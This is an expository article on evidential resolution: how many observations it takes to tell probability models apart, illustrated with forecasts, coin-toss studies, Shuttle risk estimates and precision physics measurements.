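# Evidential resolution: how finely evidence can tell probability models apart

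## What it means for evidence to tell two probabilities apart

Evidential resolution is the smallest difference between probability models that a body of evidence can detect at a stated error rate. A kitchen scale marked in grams cannot show which of two letters is a milligram heavier, and evidence has a similar limit. It may be enough to distinguish a 1% chance from a 50% chance but not a 10% chance from a 20% chance. This limit matters wherever people assign probabilities to uncertain claims, including in particle physics, weather forecasting, elections and estimates of the risk of human extinction.

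Two forecasters estimate the chance of a flood in a certain town next year. The first says 10% and the second says 20%. Each forecast is a very simple probability model, a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible observation. The first model assigns 0.1 to a flood and 0.9 to no flood, and the second assigns 0.2 and 0.8. A flood is 0.2/0.1 = 2 times as probable under the second model as under the first, while no flood is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as probable under the first as under the second. Each of these numbers is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one model divided by its probability under another.

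An observer's prior is the probabilities she gives the models before taking the evidence into account, and her posterior is the probabilities she gives them afterwards. By Bayes' rule, her posterior odds are her prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If she starts undecided, at 1 to 1, a flood year moves her to 2 to 1 for the second forecaster (67%), and a dry year moves her to 1.125 to 1 for the first (53%). If she starts at 4 to 1 for the first forecaster because of his better record, she still favors him after a flood, at 2 to 1.

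Her credence (her degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1) changes even less. While she is undecided between the models, she should give the flood a credence of 0.15. If the same two models apply to the following year, a flood raises her credence in another one to 0.167, and a dry year lowers it to 0.147. A dry year is also the more likely result whichever forecaster is right. Even if the second forecaster is right, four years in five will be dry and count slightly against him.

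The definition of evidential resolution includes an error rate because any two different models can be distinguished in principle, given enough data and enough tolerance for mistakes. The physicist Balasubramanian (2008), in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, describes a guessing game in which data come from one of two distributions. Distinguishability is measured by how well a person can guess which one, given the chance of each of the two possible mistakes. After one flood season, the natural rule is to pick the forecaster who said 20% if there was a flood and the one who said 10% if there wasn't. This rule errs 10% of the time when 10% is the truth and 80% of the time when 20% is the truth. The average is 45%, compared with 50% for a random guess. To keep both kinds of mistake down to 5% with a single yes-or-no outcome, the two models would have to give probabilities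 of 5% and 95%. One outcome therefore has an evidential resolution of 90 percentage points at that error rate.

Statisticians speak of distinguishability rather than "evidential resolution", which is not a settled term. *On the criticality of inferred models* (2011), for example, uses the idea of distinguishability to work out which models a finite data set cannot separate. The same idea gives a way to count models. A coin's bias can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, but neighbouring values predict almost the same data. For this reason, *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* interprets one standard measure of a model family's complexity as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions in the family.

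### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain probabilities

How uncertain an outcome is and how tightly the evidence fixes its probability are separate questions. No yes-or-no outcome is more uncertain than the toss of a fair coin, yet the evidence fixes the probability of heads very precisely. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 tosses from 48 people and counted 175,421 heads. That puts the probability of heads at 0.500, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the prior) from 0.498 to 0.502. These data make the next toss no easier to predict, but they rule out a 51% chance of heads.

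In 2007 Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery predicted from the physics of a wobbling coin that it would land on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Bartoš and colleagues counted 178,079 same-side landings, a proportion of 0.508 with an interval from 0.506 to 0.509. The interval excludes 0.5, so these tosses are enough to distinguish a probability of 50.8% from one of 50%.

A forecast of 50% can therefore come from good information or from having nothing to go on. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) defends the even forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election by comparing them to a bookmaker's even line on two well-matched teams, where the best information may be that they are equally likely to win. EA Forum's *Credal resilience* compares a coin that has been tossed thousands of times with one whose bias, if any, could run either way, and assigns a credence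 of 0.5 in both cases.

A probability can be near 0 even when the evidence barely determines its value. After the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident. It reported estimates of the chance of losing vehicle and crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. On either estimate the next flight would very probably return safely, but the chance of loss was uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

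The record of safe flights did little to narrow this gap. According to NASA's *STS-51L*, Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th mission, so 24 had gone before. If flights are independent and the risk stays constant, 24 safe flights in a row have a probability of 0.99²⁴ = 0.786 on the engineers' figure and 0.99999²⁴ = 0.9998 on management's. The likelihood ratio is 1.27 in management's favour, which is about as weak as the evidence from one or two dry years in the case of the two flood forecasters. The loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure. Feynman saw that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, testing would yield "nothing but a string of perfect flights", from which no precise figure follows. He also saw that safe landings were not the only evidence. The designers had never intended the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints to erode,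 but hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights. A machine with a 1-in-100 failure rate tends to show trouble of this sort well before a fatal accident.

A probability alone does not show how much evidence lies behind it. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two observers of coin tosses. Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads, and Ahmed has seen 100, 30 of them heads. Both estimate the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3. But Ahmed's tosses favour a 30% coin over a fair one much more strongly, with a likelihood ratio of about 3,700, compared with about 2.3 for Beatrice's. He can therefore very nearly rule out a fair coin, while she can't.

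The difference also affects how far each estimate moves when new data arrive. Suppose Beatrice and Ahmed each see ten more tosses, 6 of them heads, and report the running proportion of heads. Beatrice's estimate rises from 0.30 to 9/20 = 0.45, and Ahmed's rises from 0.30 to 36/110 ≈ 0.33. Philosophers call Ahmed's credence more resilient, meaning that they expect it to move less under new evidence. Someone who hears only the two original estimates and averages them gets 0.3 but can't tell how far that average should move.

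### Other things that "resolution" can mean

In forecast verification, Murphy resolution (after the meteorologist Allan Murphy) is how far outcome frequencies differ between forecast categories. If it rains on 10% of the days that a forecaster labels "10%" and on 80% of those that she labels "80%", her Murphy resolution is high. It is zero if she says 30% every day. Murphy resolution measures how well a set of forecasts sorted the days, not whether the record is long enough to separate skill from luck. Over twenty days, a poor forecaster can score well on it by accident. In Bayes linear statistics, *The system resolution uncertainty* uses "resolution" in another technical sense, for the amount of prior uncertainty that data remove.

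Forecasting platforms also say that a question "resolves" when somebody rules on whether the event happened. "Settling" is a clearer word for this ruling, which concerns only the outcome. When the town's flood question settles as "no", the ruling may be beyond dispute, but it barely helps us choose between probabilities of 10% and 20%.

Accuracy is a separate matter, because one forecaster can be more accurate than another without any available evidence showing it. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) simulate a run of elections in which the favourite's true chance of winning is always 89%. One forecaster says 89% every time, so he is perfectly calibrated, meaning that his stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The simulation compares him with less accurate rivals by Brier score,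 the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, on which lower is better. Against a rival who always says 50%, he needs seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of the better score. Against a rival who always says 85%, he needs 2,588 years. These conditions are generous, because the elections are independent and the true probability never changes.

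### What sets the limit

How finely a body of evidence can separate probabilities depends on the number of independent observations, the noise in each one, how trustworthy the model linking the evidence to the claim is, and whether anyone ever sees the outcome.

More observations make it easier to tell two probabilities apart, as the same-side coin shows. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku each made 20,000 tosses, Larwood always starting with heads up and Ku with tails up. Larwood got 10,231 same-side landings and Ku got 10,014. The result was considered ambiguous until Bartoš and colleagues collected nearly nine times their combined total. The observations must be independent, though, as Babic and colleagues stress. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among the hundred that Ahmed watched, the pair has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses, not 33 in 110.

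Partial overlap is harder to spot. The 56 state and district results in a US presidential election are partly overlapping tests of a forecaster, because polls that miss one candidate's supporters in Michigan will probably miss them in Wisconsin too. Grimmer and colleagues show that when errors correlate within an election, part of the uncertainty about a forecaster's accuracy shrinks only with more elections, not with more states or counties. The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones, can be a small fraction of the raw count.

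Noise is the scatter in each observation that has nothing to do with the difference at issue. Coin tosses are a very noisy way to measure a bias of 0.8 percentage points, since each toss shows only heads or tails. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery instead tied ribbons to coins, filmed tosses at high frame rates and measured the wobble itself. A modest number of these cleaner observations was enough for their prediction of about 51%, but getting from wobble to 51% requires a physical model of the coin's flight, and the prediction was only as good as that model.

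How far we trust the model can matter even when data are plentiful. Bartoš and colleagues compared the hypothesis of a same-side bias with the hypothesis of no bias using a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that may spread their probability over a range of values. Treating everyone's tosses as alike gave a Bayes factor of 1.76 × 10¹⁷ in favour of the bias. Their main analysis allowed for differences between people, whose proportions of same-side landings ranged from 0.487 to 0.601, and gave 2,359. That is still very strong evidence, but changing this one assumption about the same tosses reduced the Bayes factor by a factor of about 75 trillion.

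For very small probabilities, doubt about the model can swamp everything else. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the probability that a reader wants is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

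Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it did. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is just over that, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the total comes from these two rough guesses. Repeating the same calculation doesn't shrink the second term, but another, independent argument can. When the report's figure is moderately high, the correction hardly matters. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it changes 10% to 10.001%.

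Finally, someone has to observe the outcome. If nobody records whether the town flooded, both forecasters keep the odds they started with. Sometimes the forecast is worded too vaguely to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes it come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Sometimes the wait is too long. Feynman worked out that, at management's figure for the risk of losing a Shuttle, NASA could have launched one every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. And if the forecast concerns human extinction, the outcome that would most strongly favor a high estimate over a low one leaves nobody to observe it. Forecasters then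 have to rely on indirect signs, as the Shuttle engineers did with the eroded O-rings, and the value of those signs depends on the model that connects them to the disaster.

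## How much data it takes to separate two probability models

After one dry year, an observer who started undecided is only 53% confident in the forecaster who gave a flood a 10% chance rather than 20%. A longer record would move her further, and she can work out in advance roughly how many years she needs. If the years are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole record is the product of the yearly ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to average. Each dry year adds ln 1.125 = 0.118 to the log likelihood ratio for 10% over 20%, and each flood subtracts ln 2 = 0.693. If 10% is right, nine years in ten are dry, so the average gain per year is 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.037.

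This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy: the expected log likelihood ratio per observation when one of the two models is true. For a true model P and a rival Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. The divergence is zero if P and Q assign the same probability to everything and positive otherwise, so on average evidence favours a true model over a false one. For a yes-or-no event to which the true model gives probability p and the rival gives q, the sum has two terms:

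D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

After n independent observations, the expected log likelihood ratio is nD. An observer who starts by giving both models equal probability needs a likelihood ratio of about 20 to become 95% confident in one of them. Since ln 20 is about 3, that takes about 3/D observations. The flood forecasters would need about 82 years of data if 10% is right and 68 if 20% is right. The figures differ because the divergence, D, depends on which model is true.

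| True probability | Rival | Divergence per trial | Trials for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.0204 | 147 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.000200 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.0367 | 82 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.00312 | 960 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.000307 | 9,700 |

The ratio of 20 is typical in the sense that its logarithm equals the expected log likelihood ratio. The average ratio is much larger (about 400 after 147 tosses of a fair coin) because a few runs with very high ratios pull it up. About one in eight sets of 147 fair tosses contains so many heads that it wrongly favours 60% over 50%.

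When the two probabilities are close, a simpler formula does nearly as well. Write the rival as q = p + d and use the approximation ln(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2, which holds for small u. The two terms of the divergence become −d + d²/(2p) and d + d²/(2(1 − p)). The parts in d cancel, which leaves

D ≈ d²/(2p(1 − p)).

The number of trials needed for a ratio of 20 is then about 6p(1 − p)/d². Halving the difference d quadruples the number of trials needed. For 50% against 60%, the formula gives 150 tosses, close to the exact 147. For 1% against 2%, it gives 593, far below the exact 960, because the formula assumes that d is small compared with p, and here they are equal.

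The table also shows that rare events take fewer trials to study when the comparison is a fixed gap in probability, but more when it is a doubling. A gap of one percentage point takes 15,000 trials to detect at 50% and 960 at 1%, because the outcomes of a rare event vary less. With rare risks, though, people usually want to know something like whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 2 in 1,000. Separating a small probability p from 2p takes about 10/p trials, enough to expect ten events at probability p. For an event that happens once a century, this means about a thousand years of data.

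### Error rates

Evidential resolution is defined by an error rate, which Stein's lemma connects to the likelihood ratio. Suppose a tester keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting P, when P is true, below some fixed level such as 5%. Let β be the smallest achievable chance of wrongly accepting P when Q is true. Stein's lemma states that, as the number of observations n grows, −(1/n) ln β approaches D(P‖Q), whatever fixed level the tester chose. In the long run, β therefore shrinks like e^(−nD(P‖Q)). If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, every 113 further tosses cut β by a factor of ten.

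The lemma gives a long-run rate, and it can mislead badly in small samples. After 147 tosses, e^(−nD) is 5%. Yet a test that wrongly rejects the fair coin 5% of the time still mistakes a 60% coin for a fair one about 21% of the time. For an actual sample size it is better to start from the scatter of the observed proportion, whose standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations out on a given side. To keep both mistakes down to 5%, the two probabilities must therefore be about 3.3 standard deviations apart:

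smallest detectable difference ≈ 3.3 √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is the evidential resolution of n independent trials at a 5% error rate. Near 50%, it is about 16 percentage points for 100 tosses and 1.6 points for 10,000. Separating 50% from 60% by this standard takes about 265 tosses rather than 147, and the flood forecasters would need more than 130 years.

If a tester wants both kinds of error to keep shrinking as data arrive, they shrink more slowly than Stein's rate. Fuchs (1995), in *Distinguishability and Accessible Information in Quantum Theory*, derives the slower rate from a guessing game like Balasubramanian's, with n samples before the guess. The guesser's chance of error is at most λⁿ, where λ is the smallest value of Σ P(x)^a Q(x)^(1−a) over all a between 0 and 1. This is the Chernoff bound, and in the long run the error falls at that rate. For two close models, the exponent, −log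 λ, is about a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the fair coin and the 60% coin, cutting the error tenfold takes about 450 tosses, compared with 113 at Stein's rate.

Which of two pairs of models is harder to separate can depend on the sample size. Fuchs gives an example that he credits to Cover. In the first pair, one coin lands heads 96% of the time and the other 4%. In the second pair, one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other never does. Suppose a guesser starts out considering both coins in a pair equally likely. After one toss, her best rule errs 4% of the time with the first pair and 5% with the second, so the first pair is easier to separate. After two tosses, the error is still 4% for the first pair but only 0.5% for the second.

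This is because one head and one tail are equally probable under both coins in the first pair, so they cancel and she has to guess. With the second pair, a single head identifies the coin, and she goes wrong only if the 90% coin lands tails every time. A third toss reduces the probability of error to about 0.47% for the first pair and 0.05% for the second. A single number can measure how far apart two models are only if it comes with a sample size or the assumption that the sample is very large.

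### Counting the probabilities that data can separate

The approximate formula for D generalizes to any model with an adjustable parameter. The divergence between neighbouring settings is about ½Jd², where J, the Fisher information, is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an observation changes as the parameter changes. One coin toss has J = 1/(p(1 − p)), and n independent tosses have n times as much. Fisher information also determines the Cramér–Rao bound, by which the variance of any unbiased estimate from n independent observations is at least 1/(nJ). For a coin, this minimum is p(1 − p)/n, and the observed proportion of heads achieves it. *On the criticality of inferred models* uses the bound to find where inferred parameters are most reliable.

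Balasubramanian uses this to count the distributions in a family that data can tell apart. He defines a region around each distribution, containing the neighbours whose divergence from it is below κ/n, where n is the sample size and κ depends on the errors the experimenter will tolerate. A sample of that size can't reliably separate distributions within the same region. He covers the whole family with these regions and counts them. The width of a region shrinks as 1/√n, so the number of distinguishable distributions in a family with k parameters grows as n^(k/2).

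If a coin with probability p of heads is tossed n times, the neighbouring biases p and p + dp are √n dp/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations apart. Integrating this distance from p = 0 to p = 1 gives a total length of π√n. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2017) also uses this length. If neighbouring biases have to be two standard deviations apart, about π√n/2 of them fit between 0 and 1, or about 16 after 100 tosses and 157 after 10,000.

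The biases that 100 tosses can tell apart are closer together near 0% and 100% than near 50%. Starting from zero, they are roughly 0%, 1%, 4%, 9%, 15%, 23%, 32%, 41% and 51%, followed by a near mirror image up to 100%. So 100 tosses separate 4% from 9% about as well as they separate 41% from 51%. This list overstates how well 100 tosses separate the biases closest to zero, because a coin with a 1% chance of heads shows no heads in 37% of runs of 100 tosses.

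The count also depends on how sure the experimenter wants to be. Two standard deviations is a loose standard, since a guess between neighbours is then wrong about 16% of the time. At a 5% error rate, the figures drop to about 10 and 95. Mastromatteo (2012), in *On the Typical Properties of Inverse Problems in Statistical Mechanics*, applies a version of Balasubramanian's count to a single magnetic spin, which points up or down and is mathematically a coin. He finds about 5 distinguishable models after 100 observations at an accuracy of 1%, and about 23 after 1,000 observations at 10%. Chai (2014), in *Studies on Point Estimators for Incomplete Tomography of Qutrits*, suggests that a person with ten tosses might tell only three coins apart, where the formula would give five: a fair coin, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. These counts all grow in proportion to √n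 but differ in the constant factor.

Each additional decimal digit of precision requires a hundred times as much data, because the differences to be detected are ten times smaller. The 350,757 tosses that Bartoš and colleagues collected determine the probability of heads to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the next digit would require 35 million tosses. Mattingly and colleagues mention John Kerrich, who was interned for five years and tossed a coin only 10,000 times.

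Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, reached the same 1/√n by considering the length needed to write numbers down. Suppose somebody wants the shortest complete description of n coin tosses. She first records an estimate of the coin's bias p, then encodes the tosses in a code tuned to that estimate. Recording the estimate to precision d takes a length of about ln(1/d), and an error of d in the estimate lengthens the code for the tosses by about nd²/(2p(1 − p)). The total is smallest when d = √(p(1 − p)/n), which is one standard deviation of the estimate. For a nearly fair coin, that is 0.05 after 100 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000, so a bias reported as 0.5273 after 100 tosses has at least two digits too many.

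Specifying each parameter to that precision takes about ½ ln n nats, and Balasubramanian finds the same term when he calculates the Bayesian probability of a whole family of models. A family with k adjustable parameters has a penalty of (k/2) ln n for its flexibility. This penalty matters when a fair coin is compared with a coin of unknown bias instead of a 60% coin. If 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads, they favour "fair" over "unknown bias, all values equally likely" by only 8 to 1. If 10,000 tosses give exactly 5,000 heads, the ratio is 80 to 1, so a hundred times the data gives only ten times the odds. Data refute an exact value much faster than they can confirm it. If the coin had been a 60% coin, the typical ratio against fairness would have multiplied by 20 every 149 tosses.

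Mattingly and colleagues use the amount of data to choose which parameter values a prior should include. They look for the prior that maximizes the information an experimenter can expect to gain from a given number of tosses, n. This prior almost always puts all its weight on a finite set of points. For a coin tossed only once, it gives probability ½ to "always heads" and ½ to "always tails". With more tosses, more points appear between these extremes, and they merge into a smooth curve only with unlimited data. There are more points than distinguishable biases, with the number of points growing roughly as n^(2/3) and the number of distinguishable biases as n^(1/2), so neighbouring points end up closer together than the data can separate.

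One objection to such a prior is that it almost certainly leaves out the coin's true bias. Another is that it depends on how many tosses the experimenter plans, so if she decides to continue, she has to change it in a way that Bayes' rule does not describe. Mattingly and colleagues accept both consequences. They compare the first to physical theories that omit, by design, detail too fine for an experiment to detect, and they treat the number of repetitions as part of the experiment's design. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it is less convincing as an account of what anyone should believe about the coin, since planning only a few tosses does not make a bias of 0.37 impossible.

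### Events that have never happened

None of these counts works well when the event has never occurred. If an event has probability p, the probability that it doesn't occur in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So after n trials without the event, we can rule out probabilities above about 3/n at a 5% error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the same ln 20 as before, because n trials without the event are 20 times as probable if the event is impossible as if p = 3/n.

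For the Shuttle's 24 safe flights before the loss of Challenger, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk per flight at 3/24, or 12.5%, with 95% confidence (the exact figure is 11.7%). The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 were both far below that limit. Ruling out a risk as high as 1 in 100 would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000, or some 820 years of daily launches.

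A clean record also sets no lower limit on the risk, because the smallest risk under consideration always makes that record most probable. The same is true of the record of human survival, which only survivors can consult.

### When more observations do not help

All of this arithmetic assumes that the observations are independent, that one of the models is true and that the models predict different data. Correlation between observations is the most common trouble and the easiest to quantify. Take m observations, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/m. Since k independent observations would give σ²/k, the effective sample size is

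m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the errors in the 56 state and district results of a US presidential election had a correlation of 0.5, the results would be worth about two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth between eight and nine. However many results there are, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The same limit applies to weather ensembles (sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions) when their members share an error.

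Successive observations are often correlated. If the correlation between one year's flood outcome and the next is r, and it shrinks geometrically as the years get further apart, n years provide as much evidence as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent years. With a correlation of only 0.2, the flood example needs 123 years of data instead of 82.

Correlation can also lead an analyst to the wrong model. Mastromatteo divides a year of trading on the New York Stock Exchange into short time windows and records whether each of the 100 most traded stocks changed hands in each window. He warns that successive windows are not in general independent draws, and that units with no effect on one another can appear to interact when the overall pace of activity drifts. More windows from the same drifting market would make the false interaction look better established.

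*On the criticality of inferred models* counts about 100,000 observations in a year of such trading, using 30-second windows, but 100 stocks can be active or inactive in about 10³⁰ combinations. Nobody can estimate that many probabilities one by one from so few observations, so the analyst has to assume a model with far fewer parameters, and the assumption may be wrong.

When the true distribution t lies outside the family of models being considered, Balasubramanian's calculation shows that more data concentrate the posterior on the member with the smallest divergence from t, but don't shrink that divergence. Suppose one forecaster puts a town's yearly flood risk at 10%, another puts it at 20%, and the real risk is 14%. The 10% forecast is slightly closer in divergence (0.0080 against 0.0123). After about 700 years, an observer who considers only these two forecasts would typically favour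 10% by 20 to 1, and after several thousand years she would be practically certain of it, even though it is wrong.

Bias can start to matter quickly in a poll. Say that half of all voters support a candidate, but 52% of respondents do because her supporters answer the phone more readily. The poll's typical error is √(b² + p(1 − p)/n), where b is the bias of 0.02, p is the share of respondents who support her and n is the number of responses. With 625 responses, the two terms are about equal and the error is 2.8 points. With 10,000 it is 2.1, and with a million it is still 2.0. Yet the pollster grows more confident in the wrong figure as responses accumulate. At 10,000 responses, the likelihood ratio would typically be about 3,000 in favour of 52% over the true 50%.

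### Models that no amount of data will separate

Two different models can give every possible observation the same probability. The divergence between them is then zero, so no amount of such data can separate them. Statisticians call such models non-identifiable. Suppose a flood requires both a severe storm and a levee failure. One engineer thinks that severe storms come in 50% of years and that the levee fails in 20% of those years. Another thinks that severe storms come in 20% of years and that the levee fails in 50% of those. Both predict a flood in 10% of years, so even a thousand years of flood records could not separate their models, although the engineers would give the town very different advice about the levee. A few decades of storm records would probably be enough to tell the models apart.

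The same problem arises in physics, with the same remedy. Chai describes two states of a quantum system with two levels, such as a particle's spin, that point in different directions. Measuring either state along a third direction, at right angles to both, gives up or down with equal probability, so repeating that measurement can't separate them. Measuring along the direction in which one state points can separate them, because that state gives the same result every time and the other gives it only half the time.

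Models more often make nearly the same predictions than exactly the same ones. Mattingly and colleagues consider a sample that contains equal amounts of two radioactive isotopes, where the experimenter records only the combined radiation at two times. Swapping the two decay rates would not change the data, so no experiment of this sort can show which isotope has which rate. The data can show whether the rates differ, but this takes many repetitions. When the measurements are noisy, the best description is a single shared rate. To distinguish two rates, the noise has to fall by a factor of about seven, which takes about 50 times as many repetitions, or, in their comparison, a year of data instead of a week. They add that realistic models often contain parameters that could not be determined "even with centuries of data" from the same experiment. In practice these are no better than non-identifiable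 parameters, and determining either requires a different kind of experiment.

### How far the prior moves the estimate

When there is little data, an estimate also depends on the prior. For a coin, the commonly used beta priors act like a record of earlier tosses. If the prior is equivalent to *a* heads and *b* tails in imaginary tosses, and the real data are *h* heads in *n* tosses, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss is (*h* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*).

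A uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1. It is neutral only about the number chosen to describe the coin. It gives a 25% chance that the probability of heads is below 0.25, but a uniform prior on the chance of two heads in a row would give the same claim a probability of 6.25%. The Jeffreys prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, doesn't depend on which number is chosen. It has a = b = ½, and Balasubramanian shows that it gives equal weight to equally distinguishable distributions. Since distinguishable biases are closer together near 0 and 1, it puts 6.4% of its weight on biases below 1%, where the uniform prior puts 1%.

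The table shows Beatrice's and Ahmed's estimates under these two priors and under a strong one worth 100 earlier tosses, half of them heads.

| Prior | Beatrice (3 in 10) | Ahmed (30 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (observed proportion) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.304 |
| Jeffreys | 0.318 | 0.302 |
| 50 earlier heads, 50 earlier tails | 0.482 | 0.400 |

Switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior moves Beatrice's estimate by 1.5 percentage points and Ahmed's by 0.2. Both shifts are small compared with the standard deviations of the estimates, which are about 13 points for hers and 4.5 for his. The strong prior, however, moves even Ahmed's estimate by ten points, and he would need thousands of tosses before its effect stopped mattering. If a prior is certain, no finite amount of data moves it. Chai gives the example of a friend whom somebody believes to be absolutely trustworthy.

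With no events in the record, the choice between mild priors matters more in relative terms. After 24 safe Shuttle flights, the uniform prior gives a 3.8% chance of losing the next one, and the Jeffreys prior gives 2.0%. The 95% upper limits are 11.3% and 7.6%. Both estimates are far above management's 1 in 100,000. A prior that starts at management's figure could be worth one loss in 100,000 earlier flights. With that prior, the 24 safe flights would hardly have changed the estimate, and the loss of Challenger would have raised it only to 2 in 100,000.

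## Precise physical measurements and what limits them

Metrology, the science of measurement, has its own terms for how finely an instrument can tell quantities apart. The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) gives the standard definitions. Its online edition, *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), lists sensitivity, resolution and discrimination threshold as separate properties of a measuring device.

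An instrument's sensitivity is the change in its reading divided by the change in the quantity that caused it. If a kitchen scale's pointer moves 2 millimetres for each extra gram, the scale's sensitivity is 2 millimetres per gram. An instrument's resolution is the smallest change in the quantity that perceptibly changes the reading. If a cook can just see the pointer move half a millimetre, the scale's resolution is a quarter of a gram. Noise or friction can make the resolution coarser. The discrimination threshold, in the wording that NPL India reproduces, is the largest change in the quantity that causes no detectable change in the reading. If a sticky pivot holds the pointer still until the cook has added more than 3 grams, the threshold is 3 grams, however fine the markings on the dial.

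None of these definitions includes an error rate. The term in the vocabulary closest to evidential resolution is the detection limit, which is defined using two error rates. It is the measured value at which a laboratory has a probability β of wrongly declaring a substance absent, given a probability α of wrongly declaring it present.

### Statistical and systematic error

An instrument can respond to tiny changes and still be wrong. Suppose a letter weighs 20 grams, and a scale reads 5 grams too high with a random scatter of 1 gram. The average of 100 weighings has a scatter of only 0.1 gram, by the same square-root law as for coin tosses, but it is still near 25 grams. Physicists call the scatter statistical error. The constant 5 grams is a systematic error, one that stays the same or changes predictably across repeated measurements.

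Repetition can't average away a systematic error, because every reading contains it. Nor can the 100 readings show that the error exists. To find it, somebody has to run a different check, such as weighing a known mass or using another scale. Once she has subtracted the 5 grams, she may still be unsure whether the right correction was 4.9 or 5.1. Physicists report this remaining doubt as systematic uncertainty.

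### The magnetism of one electron

An electron behaves like a tiny magnet. In suitable units, the simplest quantum theory gives the magnet's strength, written g/2, as exactly 1. Interactions with short-lived "virtual" particles add about 0.00116. Fan, Myers and colleagues found a value of 1.00115965218059 (*Measurement of the Electron Magnetic Moment*, 2022), with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits, or about one part in eight trillion. Measuring a fair coin's probability of heads to the same relative precision would take about 6 × 10²⁵ tosses.

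Most of this precision comes from the design. The team held a single electron in a magnetic field, in a trap cooled to a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero. The electron circles at about 149 billion cycles per second, and its spin axis turns slightly faster, by about 173 million cycles per second. Calling these two frequencies ν_c and ν_a,

g/2 = 1 + ν_a/ν_c.

Both frequencies are proportional to the magnetic field, so the field's strength cancels out of their ratio and doesn't have to be known to thirteen digits. The ratio is about 0.00116, so an error of one part in a billion in it changes g/2 by only about one part in a trillion. To find each frequency, the team applied a driving signal and checked whether the electron had jumped to another quantum state. A jump shifts the frequency of a slower oscillation of the electron, which is 114 million cycles per second, by only 1.3 cycles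 per second.

In units of 10⁻¹³, the statistical uncertainty is 0.29. Two systematic uncertainties are about three times as large: 0.94 from an unexplained broadening of the signal at ν_c, and 0.90 from the trap itself. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 1.35 here. Unlimited repetition would reduce the total only to 1.31.

The trap's metal walls form a cavity that slows the electron's loss of energy by a factor of 50 to 70. This gives Fan and colleagues time to detect a jump, but the cavity also shifts the frequencies by an amount that depends on the magnetic field. They therefore measured at 11 field strengths and corrected each result separately. The corrected values agreed, whereas a serious mistake in the correction would probably have left them scattered.

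The team also worked blind, without comparing its result with earlier measurements or predictions during the analysis. This guards against the systematic error that arises because people tend to stop looking for mistakes once a number looks right. The new value agrees with one that some of the same physicists published in 2008, but Fan and colleagues advise against averaging the two because the methods were similar and nobody knows how strongly their errors correlate.

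Physicists cannot yet use all of this precision to test theory. The predicted value of g/2 depends on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and the two best measurements of that constant disagree by 5.5 standard deviations. This disagreement limits the test to about one part in a trillion. Resolving it would make the test ten times more precise.

### The muon and its moving prediction

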